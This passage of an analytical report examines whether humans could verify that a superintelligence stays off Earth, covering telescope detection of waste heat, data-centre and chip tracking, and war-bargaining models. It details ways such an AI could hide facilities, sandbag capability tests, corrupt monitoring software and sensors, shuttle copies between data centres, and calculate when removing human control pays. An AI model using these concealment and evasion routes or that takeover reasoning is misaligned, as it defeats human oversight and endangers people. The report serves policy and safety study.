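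If two surveys each found 70% of the objects and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 91%. The real figure will probably be lower, because both will tend to miss objects that spend nearly all their time far from Earth. Small objects will also be hard to find. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) finds that the telescope would detect more than 90% of objects a few hundred metres across but only a small share of those 50 m across.

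These percentages are for asteroids and don't give the chance of finding a hidden machine. Rubin and most existing surveys detect reflected sunlight, so they could miss a black radiator that reflects hardly any light, however much heat it gives off. NEO Surveyor is a better guide because it measures heat. But the asteroids in these statistics all come fairly close to Earth at some point, and a machine could stay in an orbit that never does.

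### Telling a machine from a rock

A 1 GW facility would at first look like another asteroid through a telescope. If it ran on sunlight, its energy balance would also look natural, because it would give off about as much heat as it absorbed. A nuclear-powered facility would be easier to recognise because it would give off more heat than it absorbed from the sun.

Temperature can also help reveal a facility, depending on where it is. Near Earth's orbit, a dark asteroid averages about 5 °C, close to the temperature of a radiator that cools computers. In the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun, the average is about −104 °C, and a radiator at 27 °C would stand out. The machine could run its radiators as cold as the rocks around it, but would then need about ten times the radiator area.

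Astronomers can also look for objects whose motion gravity alone doesn't explain. *The Robots are Coming* (2026) added small extra accelerations to simulated objects and found that Rubin's standard software could still track them. At least 98% of known objects in the solar system have extra accelerations below 10⁻⁶ astronomical units per day squared (about 0.00002 m/s²), so anything above that is worth investigating. A craft that stayed just below this threshold could still change its speed by 630 m/s in a year, so it could maneuver slowly without attracting attention.

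An agreement could make the search easier by requiring the superintelligence to declare where all its facilities are, much as members of the Antarctic Treaty must declare their stations. Observers would compare the list with what their telescopes found. Any undeclared machine would be a violation, though observers would still have to check whether each undeclared object was a machine or a rock.

### Where heat would not show

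Distance is the simplest way to hide, because apparent brightness falls with the square of distance. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to find alien technology, covers a region starting about 547 astronomical units away, where a probe could use the Sun's gravity as a lens. From Earth, a machine there would look 300,000 times fainter than the same machine one astronomical unit away.

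The Sun's glare hides objects much closer to Earth. Telescopes on the ground can't look near the Sun, so this area has long been a blind spot for asteroid warnings. NEO Surveyor will watch part of it from a point 1.5 million km closer to the Sun than Earth is. China plans spacecraft for the same purpose (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

A facility in space must give off heat, but it could direct most of that heat away from Earth. A flat radiator emits most of its heat from its two faces and very little from its edge, so the facility could turn the edge towards Earth and put a cold shield in front of everything else. The NEO Surveyor telescope would hardly help us detect the heat, because seen from a facility 150 million km away, the telescope and Earth would be at most 0.6 degrees apart, and one shield could block the view from both.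 Telescopes spread around the Sun would make hiding much harder, because the facility would have to keep its heat out of view from many directions at once.

A large asteroid would be a better hiding place. One 100 km across in the asteroid belt absorbs about 1,400 GW of sunlight and gives it off as heat, so a 1 GW computer buried inside would add less than 0.1%. The rock could also store the computer's heat for some time. A gigawatt warms a cubic kilometre of rock by about 16 °C a year, and an asteroid of that size contains over 500,000 cubic kilometres. Infrared telescopes would have little chance of detecting the computer, though they might detect the excavation or the radio equipment on the surface.

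Small machines are hard to find anywhere. A human brain runs on about 20 W. If computers became as efficient as brains, 20 kW could run the equivalent of a thousand brains, and the machine would give off as much heat as an asteroid 4 m across. A dormant probe would give off even less, since it would only re-radiate the sunlight it absorbed. Surveys can therefore put a rough limit on very large computing projects, at least in the open, but they can't rule out a small, capable machine.

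### How much of the solar system has anyone searched?

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, asked how much an unsuccessful search for alien probes proves. They considered probes 1 to 10 m across and started with a 50% chance that a region contained one. If astronomers have searched a share *f* of the region closely enough to see such a probe and found nothing, the chance that the region is empty rises to 1/(2 − *f*). This is the earlier formula for empty searches with that starting probability.

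| Region | Share searched closely enough | Chance that it contains no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70 to 100% | 77 to 100% |
| Moon | At most 50% | At most 67% |
| Mars | At most 10% | At most 53% |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | At most 0.1% | About 50% |

For both the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, the answer is the same as the starting assumption. Nobody knows whether 50% is a sensible starting assumption for alien probes, and most astronomers would presumably choose a much lower figure. Starting at 50% might be more reasonable for a superintelligence that everyone knew was operating in the asteroid belt.

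Much of the Moon has not been searched thoroughly for artificial objects. A spacecraft in lunar orbit has taken pictures that show details as small as half a metre, but a 10 m satellite and a 10 m boulder would look alike in them. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest checking such objects for unusual temperatures or minerals.

Searches have improved only in some areas since then. In 2019, *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* still described the completeness of searches for artifacts in the solar system as extremely low, although existing instruments could do many of them. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a cheap method of looking for objects inside Earth's shadow. Sunlight can't reach them there, so any that shine in visible light must be producing it themselves. Prospects are also better for finding small asteroids that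 stay near Earth as it orbits the Sun. According to *Origin of asteroid (469219) Kamo`oalewa* (2026), existing surveys should find about 70% of them, and the Rubin Observatory should reach 90% by 2030.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu left out probes whose makers were hiding them, because they saw no way to test for advanced concealment. That was reasonable for a paper about aliens, but deliberate concealment is the case that matters most in an agreement with a superintelligence. Their figures are therefore best read as upper limits on what a search could prove.

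### False alarms around other stars

Astronomers have also searched for waste heat on a far larger scale, from Dyson spheres. These are hypothetical structures, or swarms of structures, that surround a star to collect its light. They would give off the energy as infrared light, so the star would look normal in visible light but too bright in the infrared.

*Project Hephaistos* (2024) checked about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven that fitted this description, all small, cool stars known as M dwarfs. The team had tried to exclude other explanations, such as dust around young stars. It also estimated how often a distant galaxy would lie behind a star by chance and add its own infrared light, and concluded that such overlaps could explain only a few of the seven.

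In 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the seven stars. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that the extra heat came from galaxies far behind the stars and about 1 arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from them in the sky. The older infrared telescope that supplied the original data blurred everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds into a single spot.

The team had underestimated the number of false alarms. The chance of a suitable galaxy behind any given star was about 1.2 in 100,000. The team applied it only to the 200,000 stars that the older telescope had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright. Using all 5 million stars instead gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think this figure is too high, because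 other checks would have removed many of the cases, but the estimate depends heavily on which stars are included.

The other five cases are less certain. Radio signals near some of these stars also suggest background galaxies. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars themselves look normal and that the data they analysed did not clearly explain the extra infrared light. They call waste heat an ambiguous sign because many natural processes can produce a similar signal.

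A machine in our own solar system would move against the stars within hours or days, so it could not be confused with a background galaxy for long. It could still be confused with an asteroid. Kurlander and colleagues expect Rubin to catalogue about 5 million asteroids in the main belt alone. If a test mistook only one in 100,000 of them for a machine, it would still raise about 50 false alarms. Each would need a closer look from a better telescope, and perhaps a visit by a spacecraft, which is at least possible within the solar system.

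### Data centres in orbit

The first large computers in space may be much closer to Earth than the asteroid belt. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). SpaceX calls the project Starmind. The satellites are to be 70 to 75 m long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). On 1 December the chipmaker Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

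SpaceX may launch far fewer than the million satellites its licence allows. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of chips in orbit. SpaceX's goal would take thousands of launches a year, but the company has clearance for only about 145 a year with its Starship rocket. Starship has reached orbit twice, and the first deadline in the licence is not until 2033. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in this case, but the launch figures don't depend on his opinion.

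*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the full constellation could carry 175 GW of computing, or 175 kW per satellite. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* reports an order for 6,000 racks of computers and a planned deployment of 1 GW, or about 170 kW per rack. The two reports are consistent if each satellite carries one rack. Neither outlet is a strong source, and the plans may change.

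Radar can track a 175 kW satellite in low orbit, telescopes can photograph it, and anyone can calculate its maximum power use from the area of its solar panels. Outsiders can also count launches and read SpaceX's filings with the FCC, so they can get a good idea of where the satellites are, how many there are and how much energy they use. Among the asteroids, the same satellite would give off as much heat as a rock 13 m across, and surveys would almost certainly miss it.

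Observers can't learn much about what the computers are doing. A satellite training a model can use the same amount of power as one answering millions of customers' questions. Large training runs sometimes make thousands of chips pause at the same moment, and an observer might notice the heat rising and falling together across many satellites. But an operator could hide this, for example by running useless calculations during the pauses. An operator could also use an electric heater to make an idle satellite look busy.

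A government can inspect computers on the ground or demand records about them. Other countries have no right to inspect a satellite in orbit, but SpaceX answers to American regulators, who could presumably make it disclose more. A superintelligence that built its own machines in space would have no such regulator, and humans would know only what they could observe and what it chose to tell them.

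So heat is useful for checking limits on how much energy a party uses or where it uses it. If an agreement allowed at most 1 GW of computing in a region, a facility giving off 5 GW of heat would at least require an explanation. But measuring heat would be nearly useless for checking a promise not to design weapons.

### How much warning would distance give?

At its closest, Mars is about 55 million km from Earth. Light takes 3 minutes to cover that distance. A craft flying straight at 20 km/s, slightly faster than the roughly 17 km/s at which Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system, would take about a month. When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, about 400 million km away, the same craft would need more than seven months.

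| Speed | From Mars at its closest | From Mars at its farthest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/s | 32 days | 7.6 months |
| 100 km/s | 6.4 days | 46 days |
| 1,000 km/s | 15 hours | 4.6 days |
| 30,000 km/s (10% of the speed of light) | 31 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| Light | 3 minutes | 22 minutes |

These times leave out acceleration and the curved paths of real spacecraft. As on the ground, any delay in noticing a craft shortens the warning. Rubin will photograph most of its survey area more than 800 times in ten years, or about once every four or five days, and astronomers need several sightings to work out an orbit. If this takes two weeks, people would have 18 days' warning of a craft that left Mars at 20 km/s, but one travelling at 100 km/s would arrive a week before anyone had identified it. Telescopes that watched Mars continuously could cut the delay to minutes.

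A fast departure is easier to see than a slow one because it takes more energy. A 1,000-tonne craft leaving Mars would need an average of at least 4,500 GW for about 30 hours to be moving at 1,000 km/s when it reached Earth, and some of that energy would show up as light or heat. But a 10 kg probe would need only about 45 MW for the same journey. If a superintelligence could do serious harm with a probe that small, observers might see nothing unusual before it arrived.

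Distance gives humans warning only of things that travel slower than light, and even then only if the distance is large. An orbital data centre is 500 to 1,000 km overhead, and anything it dropped could reach the ground within an hour. If a machine on Mars sent instructions to an accomplice or harmful software to a computer on Earth, humans would have no warning, because the signal would arrive at the same time as the first light that could reveal the transmission.

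## Could humans check that it had left Earth?

Seeing a soldier in his barracks shows that he is not in the demilitarized zone, because he can't be in two places at once. A program can run on an asteroid and on Earth at the same time, so finding a superintelligence in space does not show that it has left Earth. Observers would have to search Earth too, and they would first need to agree on what they were looking for.

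### What counts as being on Earth?

A mind made of software could be present in at least five ways. The table gives an invented rule for each. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| Form of presence | Sample rule | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | No copy may run on any computer on Earth or in orbit around it | Undeclared computers, or declared ones doing work their owner can't explain |
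| Stored copies | Nobody may keep its weights on Earth | A storage device that holds them |
| Remote control | No machine on Earth may act on its commands | Signals from space, or a hidden receiver in the machine |
| Messages | It may send messages only over one public link, at 10 kilobits per second | Transmissions to any other receiver |
| Human agents | Nobody may work for it without entering a public register | Unexplained payments or purchases, or testimony |

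Running copies are the easiest to check for because they need computers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing hardware is physical, so people can count and restrict it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. The superintelligence might leave behind a different program that it wrote to look after its interests. A ban on every AI system above some level of ability would avoid arguments about who wrote what, but inspectors would have to test for ability, and a program could do badly on purpose.

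Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be. If it had a trillion weights of one byte each, a copy would take up 1,000 GB and fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so searching the planet for copies would be hopeless. However, a stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it, so the rule on running copies matters more. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calls monitoring every copy of a deployed ordinary AI system difficult, but perhaps doable if the weights stay secure in a small number of data centres. But a superintelligence that had once run on Earth might have left copies anywhere.

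A slow link could stop the superintelligence from sending a copy of itself back later. At 10 kilobits per second, 1,000 GB would take about 25 years to arrive, compared with just over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal that would use similarly narrow links to keep AI systems from escaping their data centres. But 10 kilobits per second is about 200 words per second, more than enough to give people instructions. The limit would also fail if the superintelligence had a hidden receiver on Earth and sent it a faster signal.

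Distance makes remote control easier to recognise. A command from Mars takes at least 3 minutes to arrive, so if a robot on Earth reacts to a surprise within a second, the decision came from somewhere closer. From low orbit the delay is only a few milliseconds, so this test doesn't work.

Human agents would be the hardest to find. If, before leaving, the superintelligence had told someone to switch on a computer ten years later, investigators would have no message to intercept. They would have to rely on the same kind of evidence they use against spies and fraudsters.

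### How small a data centre could anyone find?

Several research groups have asked how governments could find data centres that break an agreement to limit AI. Their concern was cheating by humans, but a running copy of a superintelligence would need the same kind of hardware. The groups usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, and a data centre needs roughly 1 kW of electricity for each.

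*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assesses how well each method would work at four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100.

| Method | If nobody hides the facility | If somebody hides it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works down to 10,000 (10 MW) | Works only partly, even at 100,000 | No cooperation |
| Aircraft and drones | Works down to 10,000, and partly at 1,000 | Works only partly, even at 100,000 | Access to airspace |
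| Electricity records | Works at 100,000, and partly down to 1,000 | Works only partly, even at 100,000 | Help from power companies |

Cooling equipment largely determines how small a data centre satellites can identify. A 10 MW data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 m² but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 m² have even one. At 1 MW, operators can use the same kind of chillers as hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits into a 12 m container with ordinary air conditioning. Backup generators and electrical substations are also visible from above, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it maps data centres.

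The 10 MW figure is based on a single analysis, in which an automatic classifier found every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. Satellite images can also help check what a company or government declares. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with commercial announcements and found inconsistencies.

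Power use is a good clue for the largest sites. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph its transmission lines. But a hidden site might not need transmission lines if it had its own reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. Smaller sites can be hidden among other users of electricity, because a 10 MW data centre draws a steady load day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, and the largest can use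 up to 500 MW.

Whistleblowers could reveal sites that look ordinary from outside, much as a defector helped South Korea find a tunnel under the demilitarized zone. Koopmanschap and Barten give no firm size limit for this method, but it works less well on small sites, which employ fewer people who might talk. If each person who knows has a 1% chance per year of reporting the site, independently of the others, a site with 500 such people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year, while one with 20 has an 82% chance. A superintelligence could further reduce the number of people who know by using robots for maintenance, or by hiring people who thought they were running a cryptocurrency mine.

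Inspectors can find a facility of any size if they know where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that they also check known data centres for hidden rooms. A LessWrong post, *An international AI slowdown is ready*, argues that human inspectors alone could enforce a slowdown, because a government could treat a refusal to admit them as grounds for sabotage. The post compares AI facilities to uranium enrichment plants, which are very hard to hide. The comparison works for a 100 MW data centre, but a container could go unnoticed, and inspectors can't request access to one they don't know about.

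A rough standard comes from international nuclear inspectors, who aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). By the earlier calculation, a search that good would lower a 10% suspicion to about 1% if it found nothing. None of the three methods in the table works at 100 H100-equivalents, so an empty search for something that small would leave the suspicion almost unchanged.

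### Counting chips

Observers can also try to account for every chip that factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number would give a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

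Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities with only 15% of the chips, although it used public sources and looked only for large sites. It says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites under 100 MW may be too obscure to find this way and could add up to a lot of computing power.

Plan A, the proposal that Astral Codex Ten describes, is more optimistic. The AI Futures Project, the team of forecasters who wrote it, thinks that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated. That would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that its estimates remain very uncertain.

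Chip smuggling shows how hard the accounting can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock, into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. The 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI assumed 10 to 80%, guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Known allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all true, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and about 3 million at 10%.

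Many smuggled chips may sit in large data centres that inspectors could visit. But the United States lost track of hundreds of thousands of chips even though it had criminal penalties and willing prosecutors.

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced logic chips, only three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If this worked, hiders would have only old chips, which gradually wear out. But a superintelligence in space might have its own chip factories. Counting chips made on Earth would miss any it landed here, so observers would also have to watch for arrivals from space.

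### When less computing is enough

The facilities that humans would need to find keep getting smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the computing a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold per year. At that rate, work that takes 10 MW today would take 1 MW in five years, below the size that satellites can reliably find. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year (an invented rate), the two trends together would cut 10 MW to 1 MW in two years, and a container would be big enough after four. Tracking new chips would slow the gains in chip efficiency for someone hiding a facility, but not the gains from algorithms, because better algorithms also run on old chips.

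Cheats can also spread their computing over many small sites. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cheat could keep each site below that limit and link thousands of them over the internet to train one model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this method and proposes a second limit, of 1,280 GB of fast memory per cluster. The second limit would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site, and MIRI thinks it very unlikely that they would all keep the secret.

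That argument is about training a new model, which takes far more computing than running a finished one. A superintelligence that had moved to space would already be trained, so a hidden copy on Earth would only have to run. The trillion-weight copy from the earlier example takes up 1,000 GB, which would fit within MIRI's memory limit, so it could run on hardware that nobody had to register. One copy on 16 chips might be slow, and a real superintelligence might need a thousand times as much memory. But even a slow copy could earn money and rent more computers.

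Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. An agreement to keep an existing superintelligence off the Earth would become impossible sooner, once such hardware was enough to run a superintelligence.

### A crowded planet

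An unfamiliar building in Antarctica would stand out among the few dozen stations that treaty members inspect. The rest of the Earth has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a container full of chips. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 data centres, inspectors looking for perhaps one copy of the superintelligence would have to investigate 300 false alarms.

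Unlike a missile base, the copy could also move during the search. Sending 1,000 GB over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes just over five minutes, so the copy could leave a data centre when inspectors arrived and move to one they had already checked. Occasional visits work fairly well in Antarctica but would be nearly useless here, so inspectors would have to monitor every large site continuously.

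A superintelligence wouldn't need its own building, because it could rent computers through a company that looked like any other customer. Epoch AI says in the 404 Media article that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much. Humans would therefore again have to check what computers on Earth are doing, which separation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Would humans have to limit their own AI?

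Humans would probably have to give up building superintelligences on Earth. Otherwise, inspectors who found one would have to work out whether it was a human project or the exiled superintelligence, and either side might lie.

Humans would also have to open their computers to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict version in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the hardware, other instruments measure its power use and network traffic, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors can't tell what a machine is doing, its operator must switch it off.

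*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that checking AI in data centres seems possible within a few years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons, face severe political obstacles. So even a strict regime for data centres might leave robots and vehicles unchecked. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of Plan A, estimates that the monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap, but companies and governments would also lose some secrecy, the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

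The greater loss would be the AI that humans went without. Plan A would hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts for about ten years, inside monitored data centres. It still projects that economies would more than double in some years. If that is right, a world without superintelligence on Earth could be very rich, but such growth has no precedent, and the Astral Codex Ten blogger, who wrote parts of the plan, calls it a wish list. The restrictions would also have to tighten as building a superintelligence came to require less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training may spread to consumer graphics chips, so inspectors might eventually have to check gaming computers.

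These limits would make the Earth easier to search but leave humans with weaker AI for the job. Plan A relies on AI systems to watch one another and on people to follow up anything suspicious. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of the plan's safeguards could control a true superintelligence.

### Could humans trust their instruments?

In any search, data passes from a sensor through software, networks and archives to the person who reads the result. A more capable mind could interfere at any step, and two announcements from December 2026 suggest that this is a practical worry.

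On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, and security specialists had reviewed the design. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The two models' safeguards were off during the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that either model could take over a well-guarded monitoring system. But both are far short of superintelligence, and the specialists who reviewed the network had not ruled out the routes they found.

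The other announcement concerned cryptography. A sensor can sign its readings with a secret key so that anyone can check whether they have been altered, but this works only as long as nobody else can work out the key. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell whether signatures are among them. Monitoring systems could switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses. But the companies say the weaknesses had always existed in methods that human experts relied on, and a superintelligence might find weaknesses in the new standards too.

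One remedy is to use simple sensors, such as a film camera or an electricity meter with a turning disc, which have no software to corrupt and which an inspector can take apart. These would work well for checking a known place, such as a data centre whose owner says it is switched off. They would be much less useful for searching, because only computers can sort through the millions of asteroids that the Rubin Observatory should find. People could check some of the results by hand, but if corrupt software had hidden one object out of 5 million, a random check of 1,000 would have a 0.02% chance of including it.

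Offline records would make it harder to falsify past readings. Several countries could each keep prints or write-once discs in a vault and compare them from time to time, and an altered copy would differ from the others. But if the original sensor reading was false, every vault would hold the same error. Paper and film are also slow to compare, which would leave less warning time.

Independent observers help most when they have little in common. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 10% chance of fooling each of three monitoring systems. It has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three if they are independent, but the chance could be close to 10% if they all contain the same flawed chip or program. Independence would be hard to arrange because one company makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, though simple sensors don't need them. A superintelligence might also bribe or persuade the observers.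 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using cameras to protect other monitoring equipment from tampering, but the cameras would need protection too.

Governments could also test the whole system by secretly setting up a small data centre and seeing whether the monitors reported it. Repeated tests would show roughly how likely the monitors were to catch ordinary cheats. The tests would be less reliable against a superintelligence that had already corrupted the monitors, because it could let them report every test site while it hid only its own.

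## Would the arrangement last once the party in space was far stronger?

Even perfect instruments would only show that a superintelligence had kept its promise so far. Humans would also want to know whether it would keep the promise once it was far stronger than they were and might lose nothing by breaking it. Political scientists have studied this form of the commitment problem mostly as a cause of war.

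Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two states ever fight, since they could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on its likely result beforehand. One of his answers is that they can't rely on such an agreement while their relative strength is changing. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and the other will have to give way because fighting would be worse. The rising state would gladly promise not to use its future strength, since that might prevent an attack now. But both sides know the promise would be worthless once that state is stronger, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

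Nobody in this account lies or misjudges the other side's motives. Even if the declining state expects no invasion, it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Fearon argues that a Russian promise to hold back would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Better surveillance would not have solved that problem, and it would not solve the same problem with a superintelligence in space.

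Past wars give this theory some support. According to Fortna, an earlier study by Werner found that changes in two states' relative strength after a war were the most important cause of renewed fighting. Fortna also found, across 48 ceasefires, that such changes were associated with a higher risk of war. However, she warns that the expectation of war may cause the changes in strength, since a government that expects another war will build up its forces first.

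A very large gap in strength can also bring lasting peace. In Fortna's data, peace was most stable after the three wars in which one side ceased to exist or had to accept a government the victor chose: South Vietnam, Hungary and Uganda. A superintelligence and humanity might have a long peace of this kind, on terms that humans had no part in setting.

### How fast could the balance change?

Suppose a superintelligence starts in space with a thousandth of Earth's capacity, meaning roughly energy and industry, and doubles its capacity every year. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so after 20 years it has about a thousand times Earth's capacity. If Earth's economy grew by 3% a year, reaching that ratio would take about 21 years.

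| Year | Capacity in space compared with Earth's | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One thousandth | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3% |
| 8 | A quarter | 20% |
| 10 | Equal | 50% |
| 12 | 4 times | 80% |
| 15 | 32 times | 97% |
| 20 | 1,000 times | 99.9% |

The doubling rate is made up, but any steady exponential growth gives the same pattern. The machines look unimportant for most of the first decade. Then, in four years, about as long as South Korea took to find one North Korean tunnel, humans go from a 4-to-1 lead to a 4-to-1 disadvantage.

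Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how sudden a shift has to be before it leads to war. Let Δ be the increase in the growing side's chance of winning a war from one round of bargaining to the next, and let *d* be the share of what is at stake that a war would destroy. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight when

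Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total capacity and the two sides bargain once a year, the largest one-year shift in the table is about 17 percentage points, when the machines go from half of Earth's capacity to matching it. Humans would then gain by attacking if the war would destroy less than about 14% of what was at stake. If capacity doubled every month, almost the whole shift could happen within a year, and even a war that destroyed 45% could seem worthwhile. A war that destroyed half or more would never be worthwhile in this model, because the shift, Δ, can't be larger than 1.

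### Would humans attack first?

In this arrangement, humans are the declining side, so the theory predicts that they would be tempted to strike early. De Garis's Terrans attack for this reason. Humans might also attack one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that a state could strike a rival that was about to build its own superintelligence.

Fear of an early attack would also affect the superintelligence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns 1 unit in each period but may lose everything if humans shut it down. It can permanently remove their control at a one-time loss. Suppose it values each period's earnings 1% less than those of the period before.

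| Chance that humans shut it down in each period | Highest cost at which removing their control pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 49 units |
| 0.1% | About 8 units |
| Zero | Removing their control never pays, even if it is free |

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans who know this will act first. The model makes strong assumptions, namely that the AI always wins and that humans may shut down an AI that has behaved well. But it suggests that the threat of an early human attack could be the AI's main reason to attack. Humans could reduce that danger by threatening only to punish violations, though the AI might not believe them, because a declining side has a reason to strike before any violation.

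Surprise can make the problem worse. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks first and only a 30% chance if the other side does. If war would inflict losses on each side equal to 20% of the stakes, the 50-point advantage of striking first is larger than the combined losses of 40 points. No division of the stakes would then keep both sides from attacking. Attacks through software might well have a large first-strike advantage, since a victim may not know that one is under way.

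There are also reasons to doubt that humans would attack. Fearon doubts that fear of a rival's growth often causes wars by itself, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. A superintelligence would be hard to attack, since it could have copies on many asteroids and perhaps on Earth. The best time to attack would be early, when it was weak, but people would then have the least evidence that it was dangerous. A failed attack would also give a peaceful superintelligence a good reason to disarm humanity.

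### When would it still pay to stay away?

A superintelligence that weighs costs and benefits will stay away from Earth as long as

*q* × *C* + *V* > *G*

Here *q* is the chance that humans detect a violation, and *C* is the penalty they can then impose. *V* is the value the superintelligence places on leaving Earth alone, and *G* is what it would gain by taking Earth. With invented values of 20 for *C*, 1 for *V* and 10 for *G*, it stays away if the chance of detection is above 45%. If *C* falls to 5, even certain detection isn't enough. If *C* falls to zero, detection makes no difference, and it stays away only if *V* is greater than *G*.

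Humans could still see what was happening by checking, and this might give them time to take shelter, but it would no longer restrain the superintelligence. Unlike France in 1936, humans would have no effective response available.

The superintelligence can grow without upsetting the inequality. If it grows by spreading to more asteroids, both the damage humans can do and the value of one more planet shrink relative to its wealth. The danger is that it learns to defend itself, which lowers *C*, or to make more out of each tonne of rock, which raises *G*.

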